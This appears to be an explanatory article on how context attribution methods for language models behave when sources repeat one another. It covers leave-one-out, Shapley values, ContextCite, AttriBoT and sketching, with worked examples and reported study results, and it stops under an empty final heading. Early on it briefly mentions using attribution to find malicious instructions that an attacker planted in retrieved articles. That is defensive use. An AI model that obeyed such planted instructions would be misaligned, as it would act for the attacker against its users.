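# Why attribution scores become unstable when a language model's context is redundant

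## What does an attribution score measure, and when is context redundant?

A large language model writes by continuing the text it receives, which is called its context. In most applications, the context holds far more than the user's question. It may include a developer's instructions, passages that a search system has fetched (an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) and earlier turns of the conversation. Context attribution means scoring the parts of the context by how much each contributed to a given response. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named this task in *ContextCite*, and used the scores to prune long contexts before asking a question again and to find malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in retrieved articles.

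Attribution scores are hard to interpret when parts of the context repeat one another. Suppose three passages all give the same opening hour for a library, and the model reports that hour. Different methods assign different scores to the same passage, and a single method's scores can change after an edit that doesn't change the answer.

### From a probability to a value function

A language model produces its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything that came before. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer has probability 0.684. These products shrink quickly as responses get longer, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead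 (here the sum is ln 0.684 ≈ −0.38).

Computing this number doesn't require the model to generate new text. We feed it the response it already gave and read off the probability of each token in turn, a procedure called teacher forcing. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of a set of documents this way, by supplying only those documents and adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the original response.

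A source is any part of the context that receives one score, such as a sentence, a passage, an instruction or a dialogue turn. The choice of unit determines the number of scores. With sentences as sources, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples from Hotpot QA, a question-answering dataset where each context contains several short documents, had 42 sources on average. Their examples from TyDi QA, where the context is an entire Wikipedia article, had about 166.

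An ablation is a new run of the model with some sources removed. If N is the set of all sources and S is the subset that remains, the value function v(S) is the probability of the original response when the model receives only the sources in S. So v(N) is the probability with the full context, and v(∅) is the probability with only the question. The values of v on the subsets of N contain all the information that ablation can provide about the context.

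That definition leaves several choices open. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based work. One choice is the scale. Suppose that removing a source lowers the probability of the response from 0.99 to 0.90 in one prompt and from 0.10 to 0.01 in another. On the probability scale, both falls are 0.09. On the log scale, they are 0.10 and 2.30, so the second is more than twenty times as large. On the logit scale, ln(p/(1−p)), both are 2.40.

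There are also different ways to remove a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete its text, though they note that replacing it with a placeholder would also work. Deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. For example, if the sentence that introduces Charlie is deleted, a later "he" may refer to John instead.

Because v measures how likely the original wording is, it falls if removing a source makes the model output "10 a.m." instead of "ten", even though the answer is the same. A high v(S) means only that the sources in S make the response likely, whether or not it is true.

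Three families of method turn these quantities into scores. Leave-one-out (LOO) removes each source in turn from the full context and records the fall:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) computes the leave-one-out score on the log scale. This takes one model pass with the full context and one with each source removed, so a context of 42 sentences takes 43 passes.

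Other methods average over many subsets. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a source's average added value over all orders in which the sources could enter the context. Computing it exactly requires v for every subset, which means 1,024 values for ten documents and more than four trillion for 42 sentences. In practice, researchers sample subsets or, as in ContextCite, fit a surrogate model to the results of random ablations. The surrogate is a simple linear formula whose weights serve as scores.

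Gradient methods measure how fast the response's probability changes under tiny changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, without removing any of the context. *TracLLM* (2025) describes scoring a source by adding up the absolute values of the gradient's components for each token, then summing over the source's tokens. The paper also warns that gradients can be very noisy.

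### Cause and support

All three families are meant to find what caused the response to be likely, but a reader who sees a citation usually wants a passage that supports the claim. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these two aims in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution identifies sources that caused the model to produce it. They defined contributive attribution for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the term to context, where the comparison takes much less compute because it only requires deleting some text and running the model again.

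Corroboration is a relation between two texts. As Worledge and colleagues point out, the sources that support an output still support it if a different model produces it. Contribution depends on the model, since two models could write the same sentence from the same context while relying on different parts of it.

A passage can cause an answer without supporting it. For example, a notice that the library "reopens on the tenth" might lead a model to answer wrongly that it opens at ten. A passage can also support an answer without causing it, if the model learned the fact in training and would have given the same answer anyway. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that attribution scores can therefore be low for a passage that plainly supports the response.

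Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often citations go wrong in this way. They chose a value, such as a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had relied on the passages, and if it repeated the old value, it had relied on memory. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 800 questions per condition from the ASQA dataset. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers the test could classify came from memory.

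The share depends on how obviously wrong the false value is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation, about the same rate as for answers that followed the passages, even though the passages no longer contained the value given.

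Repetition can also make a source that supports the answer unnecessary, even when the model can't answer from memory. If two sources both state the answer, both fully support it, but the model needed only one of them. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated evidence in long documents, therefore separates three ways a passage can matter. Region necessity is whether the answer changes when one region of the document is removed. Fact dependence is whether it changes when every statement of the fact is removed. Source attribution is which statement the model actually used. Ablation can settle necessity and dependence but not source attribution. If regions A and B state the same fact, researchers can hide A, B or both, but none of these tests shows which region the model used when it had both.

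### Kinds of redundancy

Sources are redundant when they can stand in for one another, so that removing one changes little while another remains. The table compares three kinds of redundancy with two relations that are easy to confuse with them. The prompts are invented. The last column gives idealised values on the log scale, rescaled so that v is 0 with neither source and 1 with both. We assume that the opening hour and the closing hour are equally hard to guess.

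| Relation | Question | Source A | Source B | v(A), v(B), v(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | When does Tollan library open on Saturdays? | Tollan library opens at ten on Saturdays. | Tollan library opens at ten on Saturdays. | 1, 1, 1 |
| Paraphrases | When does Tollan library open on Saturdays? | Tollan library opens at ten on Saturdays. | On Saturdays the doors of Tollan library open at 10 a.m. | about 1, about 1, 1 |
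| Partial overlap | What are Tollan library's Saturday hours? | Tollan library is open from ten to four on Saturdays. | Tollan library opens at ten on Saturdays. | 1, ½, 1 |
| Complementary sources | What are Tollan library's Saturday hours? | Tollan library opens at ten on Saturdays. | Tollan library closes at four on Saturdays. | ½, ½, 1 |
| Sources that work only together | When does Tollan library open on Saturdays? | On Saturdays Tollan library opens an hour after the market. | Tollan market opens at nine on Saturdays. | 0, 0, 1 |

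These cases differ in how the sum v(A) + v(B) compares with the value of the pair. The sum is larger than the pair's value when the sources are redundant, because it counts the same information twice. It equals the pair's value when the sources are complementary and is smaller when they work only together.

The comparison depends on the scale, though. Suppose the model gives each of the two hours correctly with probability 0.1 when no source states it and 0.9 when one does. The full answer then has probability 0.01 with no source, 0.09 with one and 0.81 with both. On the log scale, each source adds 2.20 and both together add 4.39, so the sources are complementary, as they should be. On the probability scale, each adds 0.08 alone but both together add 0.80, so the same sources look as if they work only together. Perfect substitutes don't have this problem, because if v(A), v(B) and v(A and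 B) are equal on one scale, they are equal on all of them.

Redundancy also depends on the question. The two sentences in the partial-overlap row become full substitutes if the user asks only what time the library opens.

Nematov and colleagues built test sets for three of these relations, which they call redundancy, complementarity and synergy (sources that work only together). Each set had 20 questions about fictional places and people, so that the model could not answer from memory. They report that they could not tell duplicates from complementary documents by the documents' utility values alone, because in both cases one document had a high value and the other a slightly lower one. By the comparison above, telling them apart also requires the value of the pair.

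Yuan and colleagues annotated 420 questions from two benchmarks of long, illustrated documents to study how common repetition is in real documents. They call a second statement of a required fact a strict copy if it gives the same entity and the same value, and a loose copy if it supports the same conclusion less precisely, as "about a third" does for 33%. They do not count regions as copies if they establish a fact only when read together.

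In MMLongBench-Doc, the scheme applied to 154 test questions, and 19.5% of them had a strict copy outside the location that the benchmark marks as the evidence. In MMDocRAG, where a retriever had already picked candidate passages for relevance, 28% of 196 questions had a strict copy, or 42% if loose copies are included. Copies were much more common for questions on financial reports, where 14 of 26 had one, than for those on tutorial slides, where 4% did.

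Claude, a language model, annotated the questions. Two human reviewers re-annotated 60 of them and found that Claude's errors were mostly missed copies. Correcting for those errors would put both rates at about a third, but the correction is rough because it is based on only 15 copy-free questions per benchmark. Still, a method that fails on repeated evidence will fail on a sizeable minority of ordinary questions.

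### The duplicate example

The arithmetic of repetition is easiest to follow in an extreme case. Let k sources each state the answer, and let

v(S) = 1 if S contains at least one of the k sources, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

With k = 3 there are eight subsets. Seven have value 1, and only the empty one has value 0, so removing one or two copies changes nothing, while removing all three loses the answer. Adding irrelevant sources to the context doesn't affect v. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which many sources hold the same information and only excluding all of them would affect the response.

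In a real model, the probability might be 0.05 with no copy, 0.93 with one and 0.97 with two. The idealised 0-to-1 values are best read as probabilities or as a rescaled quantity, not as log-probabilities, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. The idealisation still keeps the properties that matter, including the symmetry that exchanging any two copies does not change v. If a method gives one copy a higher score than another, the difference must therefore come from something other than v, such as sampling noise or an arbitrary rule for breaking ties.

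### Two meanings of "correlated"

Redundant sources are often described as correlated, which can mean either that they tend to appear together across prompts or that they can replace each other within one prompt. Neither property implies the other. A patient's name and prescribed dose nearly always appear together in hospital records, but neither can replace the other. A press release and a forum post may happen to state the same figure in one search result and never appear in the same context again.

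Correlation describes how sources vary together across a distribution of prompts, while replaceability depends on the value function v over subsets of a single context. Which of the two affects the scores depends on what v substitutes for an absent source. Sarpong and Commey distinguish an interventional value, which substitutes material drawn independently of the remaining sources, from a conditional value, which substitutes material that usually accompanies them. The two values agree only when the features are independent.

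Suppose half of a company's prompts contain both the instruction "Reply in French" and the remark "The customer lives in Lyon", and the other half contain neither. The model replies in French exactly when the instruction is present, regardless of the remark. If we keep only the remark from a prompt with both sentences, the conditional value of a French reply is 1, because the remark never occurs without the instruction in these prompts. The interventional value is ½, the same as if we kept neither sentence. The conditional value therefore makes the remark look like a perfect substitute for the instruction, even though the remark has no effect on the reply.

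Deletion, the usual ablation for language models, removes text without replacing it, so correlation across prompts does not affect v directly. It can still affect v through the model. If the model learned in training to infer French from Lyon, the remark can replace the instruction, and v will reflect this.

### Three kinds of instability

Scores can be unstable under an output-preserving change, meaning an edit to the context that leaves the answer the same. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, objecting that rewording an instruction or reordering passages can shift scores while the output stays the same. In the duplicate example, we add a copy of the one source that states the answer. The value of the full context is 1 before and after, but the value without the original source rises from 0 to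 1. The answer has not changed, but v has, on a subset that the user never sees. So a shift in scores after such an edit does not by itself prove that the method has made a mistake.

Scores can also change when the same method runs again on the same context with new random ablations. Suppose there are five copies and each ablation keeps each source independently with probability ½. The copies' effect shows up only when an ablation drops all five, which happens once in 32 draws on average. A run of 32 ablations never drops all five with probability (31/32)³² ≈ 0.36, so two runs can give quite different scores for the same context.

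To measure this, Worledge and colleagues call an attribution system consistent to within ε if the expected distance between the sets of sources it selects in separate runs is at most ε. If one run selects sources 1, 2 and 5 and the next selects 1, 4 and 5, the runs share two of four sources, and the Jaccard distance between them is 0.5. Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite's rankings of text blocks were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 ablations on the small model Qwen3-4B, and they reported only averages. More ablations reduce this kind of instability, and leave-one-out avoids it because it involves no random sampling.

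Two methods can also disagree about the same response in the same context. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The comparison covered feature attribution in general rather than language-model contexts, but the reason Sarpong and Commey give for the disagreement also applies there. The methods rest on different mathematical choices and so measure different things, which more computation will not change. In the duplicate example, leave-one-out measures only the effect of removing a copy from the full context, while the Shapley value also counts the orders in which that copy comes first, so for any k above 1 the two methods disagree even when both are exact.

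## Why does leave-one-out give repeated evidence almost no credit?

The leave-one-out score of source i is v(N) − v(N without i). In the duplicate example, where v is 1 as long as at least one copy remains, a single copy scores 1 because removing it lowers the value from 1 to 0. If there are two or more copies, removing any one leaves another in place, so each copy scores 1 − 1 = 0. The total of the scores therefore falls from 1 to 0 when a second copy is added, and it stays at 0 however many more are added.

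The scores can jump for the same reason. If we delete one of two copies, the other copy's score rises from 0 to 1. Conversely, the most important source in the context can fall to a score of 0 when a search system fetches a second page with the same fact.

Two passages can also both score 0 because the model can answer from its training alone, so v is 1 even without them. Leave-one-out can't distinguish this case from duplication because it uses only v(A and B), v(A) and v(B), which are all 1 in both cases. The cases differ in v(∅), which leave-one-out never computes. One more run with both passages removed would provide it, but the number of such extra runs grows quickly with the number of sources.

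For two sources whose value is 0 when neither is present, a short rearrangement shows where the credit goes:

LOO(A) + LOO(B) = v(A and B) − [v(A) + v(B) − v(A and B)].

The bracket measures the overlap between the sources, and the two scores add up to the pair's value minus this overlap. For complementary sources, the overlap is zero and the scores add up to the pair's value. For sources that work only together, the overlap is negative and the total is too high. Each source scores 1, so the total is twice the pair's value.

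Leave-one-out gives each source the value it would add if it entered the context last. A copy that comes last adds nothing, because an earlier copy has already supplied the answer.

### Near-duplicates and tiny scores

Two real passages are rarely perfect substitutes, so their scores usually come out very small rather than zero. Suppose that passages A and B both state the answer and that the response has these log-probabilities:

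| Sources kept | Log-probability of the response | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.05 | 0.951 |
| B only | −0.07 | 0.932 |
| A only | −0.06 | 0.942 |
| Neither | −6 | 0.002 |

Passage A scores −0.05 − (−0.07) = 0.02 and passage B scores 0.01. Removing both lowers the log-probability by 5.95. The two scores together account for about half a percent of that drop, and the other 5.92 is overlap. Switching to the logit scale helps only a little. The scores become 0.35 and 0.19, which together make up 6% of the pair's contribution of 8.97.

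Either passage alone raises the probability of the response from 0.2% to more than 93%. But expressing such scores as percentages of their sum gives passage A 67% and passage B 33%, which would lead a reader to think that A contributed twice as much as B.

The percentages are also fragile. Suppose somebody rewords the passages without changing the facts. The log-probability with both passages stays at −0.05, but it becomes −0.06 without A and −0.08 without B. The scores are now 0.01 for A and 0.03 for B, so A gets 25% of the total and B gets 75%. The ranking has reversed, although neither ablated probability moved by more than two percentage points.

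Dividing by a tiny total magnifies the change. If the original scores had been 2 and 1, the shares would also have been 67% and 33%, but the same edit would have changed the scores to 1.99 and 1.02, and the shares to 66% and 34%. For scores in a fixed ratio, the effect of a given small change on the shares is inversely proportional to the sum of the scores.

Negative scores make the percentages worse. Removing a source sometimes makes the response slightly more likely, which gives the source a negative score. Scores of 0.02 and −0.01 would give shares of 200% and −100%.

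Rounding errors can matter when scores are this small. Liu and colleagues found small differences between leave-one-out scores computed from scratch and scores computed by reusing stored intermediate results, although the two should be identical in theory. An error in the third decimal place is harmless for a source that scores 5, but it could determine which of two near-duplicates ranks first. Getting the same ranking in repeated runs would not make it meaningful.

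### A test with cloned agents

The same arithmetic applies when we score agents, which are separate instances of a language model working on parts of one task. The value of a group of agents is the grade their joint answer receives. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which three agents produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent has a Shapley value of 14/3 and a leave-one-out score of 0.

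They also compared the methods on 50 medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against a list of weighted criteria. Three agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash, handled separate parts of each question. The researchers graded every combination of agents to get exact Shapley values, then measured how far leave-one-out differed from them. They repeated this with four agents. They also reported a redundant case for each version. In the three-agent version, they gave every role an identical clone and added up the clones' scores by role.

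| Setting | Rank agreement with Shapley (Kendall's τ) | Total error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0.575 | 15.08 |
| Three agents, redundant | 0.000 | 21.18 |
| Four agents | 0.443 | 14.43 |
| Four agents, redundant | 0.000 | 17.00 |

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, averaged over the questions.

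The results in the redundant rows seem to have been calculated rather than measured. Jiang and colleagues call the cloning an "assumption", and the other methods in the three-agent comparison have identical results with and without clones. If each clone replaces its original perfectly, every leave-one-out score is 0 by definition, so the error is the average total size of the Shapley values. The test doesn't rule out that two real clones might differ in wording, or that the model that merges the answers might respond to the repetition.

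On that reading, the redundant rows provide a baseline for the others, because they show the error from giving every agent a score of 0. That error is 21.18 with three agents and 17.00 with four. Without a clone, leave-one-out's errors were 15.08 and 14.43. So even before redundancy was added, its error was most of the way to that of scores with no information about the size of each agent's contribution.

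One of Jiang and colleagues' cases suggests why. The Shapley values for agents A, B and C were 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. Partial overlap between A and B would produce exactly these scores, although Jiang and colleagues present the case as a loss that occurs even without redundancy. Suppose B's answer alone earns all 14 points, A's earns 6 of the same points, and C's earns none. Removing A then leaves the total unchanged, and removing B lowers it by only the 8 points that A doesn't cover. Leave-one-out therefore credits neither agent with the 6 shared points, while the Shapley value splits them equally, giving A 3 points and B 11.

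### A test with retrieved documents

Nematov and colleagues ran two experiments on ordinary retrieved documents, using 100 questions from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset, and 100 from the biomedical dataset BioASQ. Each question came with ten documents: five relevant, four on the same topic that didn't help answer it, and one unrelated. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B. With only ten documents per question, they could compute exact Shapley values.

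The first experiment measured how closely methods that need less computation reproduced the Shapley scores. Leave-one-out was among the weakest overall, but like the other methods, it chose the same most important document as the Shapley values in roughly 80% of cases. In most of these questions, the top document probably contained something that the others lacked. If most questions had two perfect substitutes at the top, leave-one-out would give both of them zero, and this much agreement would be surprising.

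The second experiment tested the rankings against the effect of removing several documents at once. For each k from 2 to 5, the researchers tried every set of k documents and found the one whose removal lowered the log-probability of the response the most. They then checked what fraction of this set appeared in each method's top k. These are the results for Natural Questions, as ranges across the three models, with the fraction that a random choice would find on average:

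| Documents removed | Random choice | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.73–0.80 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.70–0.78 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.52–0.57 | 0.73–0.78 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59–0.61 | 0.74–0.78 |

For sets of five, leave-one-out did only about ten percentage points better than chance. On BioASQ, it came closer to exact Shapley values, finding 65% to 76% of the most damaging documents compared with their 78% to 82%.

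When documents repeat the same evidence, leave-one-out can miss part of the pair whose removal does the most damage. Suppose documents A and B both state the main fact, and document C adds a detail. Removing C lowers the answer's score by 0.5, removing A or B alone lowers it by 0.02 or less, and removing A and B together lowers it by 6. Leave-one-out ranks C first and A second, so its top two include only one document from the most damaging pair, A and B.

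But Nematov and colleagues attribute the imperfect results of all the methods to dependencies between documents in general, which include sources that work only together. They didn't isolate the effect of redundancy, because they didn't label which of the five relevant documents repeated one another, and their separate test with deliberate duplicates measured how document order affects the scores. Poor results at finding the most damaging documents can also come from too little sampling. Beta Shapley, a variant of the Shapley value, found only 0.51 to 0.66 of these documents on Natural Questions when estimated from 32 ablations, even though it averages over subsets of many sizes.

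Leave-one-out needs far less computation than exact Shapley values, but ContextCite closed more than half of the gap in finding the most damaging documents with only about three times as much computation as leave-one-out. It used 32 ablations instead of 11 runs and found 65% to 73% of those documents on the same questions.

### Faster ways to compute the same score

For a long context, even one run per source takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues' system, AttriBoT, reduces the computation for leave-one-out by a factor of more than 300 in the best cases. It reuses the model's intermediate results for the text before the removed source. It can also score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs, and it can replace a large model with a smaller one from the same family. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation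 of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

Liu and colleagues judge these shortcuts mainly by how well they recover the sources with the highest exact leave-one-out scores. If two copies score 0 under the exact method, a shortcut that also gives them 0 counts as accurate. The faster approximations therefore miss repeated evidence just as the exact method does. Liu and colleagues warn that leave-one-out and any method that approximates it fail on duplicated input, and they strongly recommend removing duplicates first. This is straightforward for exact copies, but with paraphrases someone must decide how similar two passages have to be before one can be removed.

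The paragraph shortcut assumes that the scores of a paragraph's sentences add up to roughly the effect of removing the whole paragraph. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between these quantities in HotpotQA. The assumption fails when a paragraph states the answer twice, because both sentences score 0 while the whole paragraph scores 1. The high correlation suggests that this was rare in HotpotQA, and it might not hold for documents with more repetition.

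When two paragraphs are near-duplicates, a difference of 0.01 between their scores can determine whether a sentence appears decisive or gets no score at all. Suppose A and B in the example above are paragraphs with scores of 0.02 and 0.01, and only A scores high enough to be kept. AttriBoT then drops B and scores the sentences of A in the shortened context. If only one sentence in that context states the answer, removing it lowers the log-probability from about −0.06 to about −6, which gives it a score of about 5.94. With B still in the context, its score would have been about 0.02. If neither paragraph is kept, none of their sentences are scored.

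Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, take a more mathematical approach to the same goal. They give each source a weight w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully suppressed), rather than removing it completely, and apply the weight by gradually masking the model's attention to that source. The measured output becomes a smooth function φ of all the weights. Their algorithm computes derivatives in random directions to estimate this function's Taylor expansion around the full context, which is a sum of constant, linear, quadratic and higher-degree terms. From these it recovers all the leave-one-out values at once, to within an error ε. It needs on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε model evaluations, however many sources there are.

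The guarantee requires a condition called stability, which limits the coefficients of the Taylor expansion. For every positive number B, the overall size of the degree-r coefficients must be at most α(B)/Bʳ, where α(B) does not grow with the number of sources or with r. This means the high-degree terms must shrink quickly. The condition applies to the function for one fixed prompt, so it does not limit how much the scores may change when the prompt changes.

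The duplicate example shows the difference. With two copies, a smooth version of the value function is

φ(w₁, w₂) = 1 − w₁w₂,

which falls to 0 only when both copies are fully suppressed. It has no terms above degree 2, so it is stable in this technical sense. The leave-one-out score of the first copy is φ(0, 0) − φ(1, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0. If we delete the second copy from the prompt, the function becomes 1 − w₁, which is also stable, and the first copy's score is 1. Both functions meet the condition, and the score still jumps from 0 to 1.

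The permitted error, ε, also matters for near-duplicates. To rank scores of 0.02 and 0.01 reliably, ε has to be below 0.005. The formula then gives more than 400 evaluations before constant factors, while exact scores for a context of 42 sentences need only 43 runs. The algorithm saves computation when there are very many sources and a moderate error is acceptable.

Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a single prompt of 12 short text chunks, only the seventh of which contained the answer. They describe the experiments as a minimal proof of concept. The estimated coefficients shrank over the four degrees they examined, but the prompt contained no repeated evidence, so the experiments don't show how the method behaves when sources can replace one another.

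### When a zero is the right answer

Leave-one-out tests whether the response would stay the same if only one source were removed. With two duplicates, removing either one leaves the response unchanged, so a score of 0 for each is correct. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt by one passage needs exactly this information. The Shapley value, which gives each copy ½, would be misleading as an estimate of the effect of removing one copy.

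Each leave-one-out score assumes that the rest of the context stays, so two zeros don't show that both passages can be dropped. After one copy is removed, the other's score is 1, so anyone pruning a context this way has to recompute the scores after every removal. Pruning 42 sentences down to an empty context takes about 900 runs. Zero is also the wrong score for finding which passages the response drew on. Philosophers call an outcome with several sufficient causes overdetermined, and asking what would happen without one of them is a poor way to find such causes, because the others still produce the outcome.

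How much this matters in practice depends on how often sources can replace one another. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared leave-one-out with the Shapley value and two related measures, the Owen and Myerson values, which account for groups of agents and the links between them. They tested teams of four to six agents running GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks, covering planning in Minecraft, office work, web research and programming. For each benchmark, they used 100 tasks to compute the scores and another 200 to test changes based on those scores.

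Leave-one-out performed well. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley rankings, depending on whether the researchers removed an agent, replaced its model, rewrote its instructions or asked a language model to guess the effect of removing it. They then changed agents in the order that each method recommended, and the choice of method made little difference to how often the team succeeded. On the Minecraft benchmark, for teams in which all the agents communicated directly, the summary scores for removing agents in order ranged only from 0.263 to 0.270. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens.

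Part of the agreement comes from agents that no other agent can replace. Some teams had an orchestrator that assigned the work and assembled the answer, and without it the team scored little or nothing. Any sensible method ranks such an agent first. When Lu and colleagues recomputed the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation between the two methods for the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average. A set of search results may have no passage as essential as the orchestrator, so the result for agents may not carry over to retrieved passages.

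The office benchmark, WorkBench, had natural redundancy. Two of the five specialist agents had the same role, handling customer records and email, and adding the second gave no further gain. Leave-one-out gave most of the agents near-zero scores, while the Shapley value reflected what they contributed in smaller teams. The correlation between the two methods' rankings of the agents dropped to between 0.10 and 0.50.

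Even there, following either ranking led to similar success rates. The researchers were using the scores to decide which agent to change, and leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing one. On WorkBench, removing the agent that leave-one-out identified as the best to drop raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%.

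## How do Shapley values and random-removal methods share credit among copies?

Unlike leave-one-out, the Shapley value also counts what a copy adds when few or no other sources are present. For a context with n sources, the Shapley value of source i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

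In the duplicate example, a copy adds 1 if it comes before all the other copies and 0 otherwise. Each of the k copies is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k. With three copies and no other sources, a copy adds 1 only to the empty set, which has weight 0! × 2!/3! = 1/3. Irrelevant sources don't change the result because they don't affect which copy comes first.

The same answer follows from two of the conditions that define the Shapley value. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) sets out these conditions for scoring training examples. Symmetry requires equal scores for sources that always add the same amount, and efficiency requires the scores to add up to the value of the full set. If k equal scores add up to 1, each must be 1/k. A second copy therefore halves the first copy's score, but the total stays at 1.

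*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for exact Shapley values by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. It stores a numerical representation of the text that precedes each context token. To score a response token, it finds the context tokens with the most similar preceding text and takes a vote among them. A set of context tokens has value 1 if its vote picks the response token and 0 otherwise. The computation for exact Shapley values under this voting rule grows only with the square of the number of tokens.

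These scores describe the voting rule rather than the language model, but repetition has the same effect on them. Suppose the nearest neighbour alone decides the vote, the k nearest tokens are copies of the right answer, and all the others are wrong. The vote is right whenever at least one copy remains, so each copy again gets 1/k.

### What copies take from a rival

Suppose that m websites republish the same press release, one newspaper independently reports the same fact, and the model can answer from any one of these sources. The m + 1 sources are then interchangeable in the value function, so each gets 1/(m + 1) of the credit, and the copies of the press release get m/(m + 1) in total. The press release gets 50% of the credit with one copy, 80% with four and 90% with nine. The newspaper's share falls from 50% with one copy of the press release to 10% with nine.

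Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. In games with diminishing returns, where a player adds less as the group grows, a player who splits into two identical copies never loses total Shapley credit and may gain some. Only the first copy to arrive adds anything, and with more copies the first one tends to arrive earlier, when there is more left to add.

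In one of their examples, a player adds 3 when it arrives first, 2 on average when it arrives second and 1 when it arrives third. Each position is equally likely, so its Shapley value is 2. After it makes a copy, the weights on these three amounts change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the player and its copy together receive 7/3. By the same formula, three identical players would together receive 5/2.

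Whether extra copies take credit from a rival source depends on whether the two sources overlap. If the press release gives a library's opening hour and the newspaper gives its closing hour, the first copy of the press release adds the same amount wherever it falls in the order, so further copies take nothing from the newspaper. Sengupta and colleagues warn that crediting repeated statements can create a false impression that many sources agreed. With Shapley values, each copy's score falls as more copies are added, but readers risk getting this impression if they add up the copies' scores or count the sources with positive scores.

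### How ContextCite works

In ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the linear surrogate in five steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the sources. Each source stays with probability ½, independently of the others.
2. Run the model on the shortened context and compute the probability of the original response. To explain a single sentence of the response, compute the probability of that sentence given the part of the response before it.
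3. Convert the probability to a logit. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while a linear formula can produce any number.
4. Repeat this for 32 or more subsets, then fit the formula: predicted logit = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Here d is the number of sources, and xᵢ is 1 if source i stayed and 0 if it did not.
5. Use the weights w as the attribution scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets weak weights to exactly zero, which lets LASSO fit more weights than there are ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example with 98 sentences and only 32 ablations. They justify using so few with a theorem about sparse regression, in which the required number of ablations grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only with the logarithm of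 the total number of sources.

The check that few sources matter used Llama-3-8B's responses to 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail, a collection of news articles to summarise, and Natural Questions. A source counted as relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. The number of relevant sources was usually small. But this is a leave-one-out test, so five perfect copies of the answer would all count as irrelevant. The result therefore shows that few sentences are individually necessary, but many could still contain the answer.

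Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of Hotpot QA, TyDi QA and CNN DailyMail, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. In one test, they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sources together and measured how much the log-probability of the response fell. In the other, they added up the scores of the remaining sources in each random ablation and compared the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the response's actual probabilities.

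With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, average attention weights, gradient size and a measure of text similarity. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out when the test removes only one source, because leave-one-out measures exactly that effect, but it needs about five times as many runs as ContextCite on TyDi QA, where contexts average 166 sentences. ContextCite improved with 64 to 256 ablations, and it also beat the baselines in a smaller evaluation on Llama-3-70B. The examples weren't labeled for repeated evidence, so these averages don't show how the methods compare on redundant contexts.

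### Evidence that effects are close to additive

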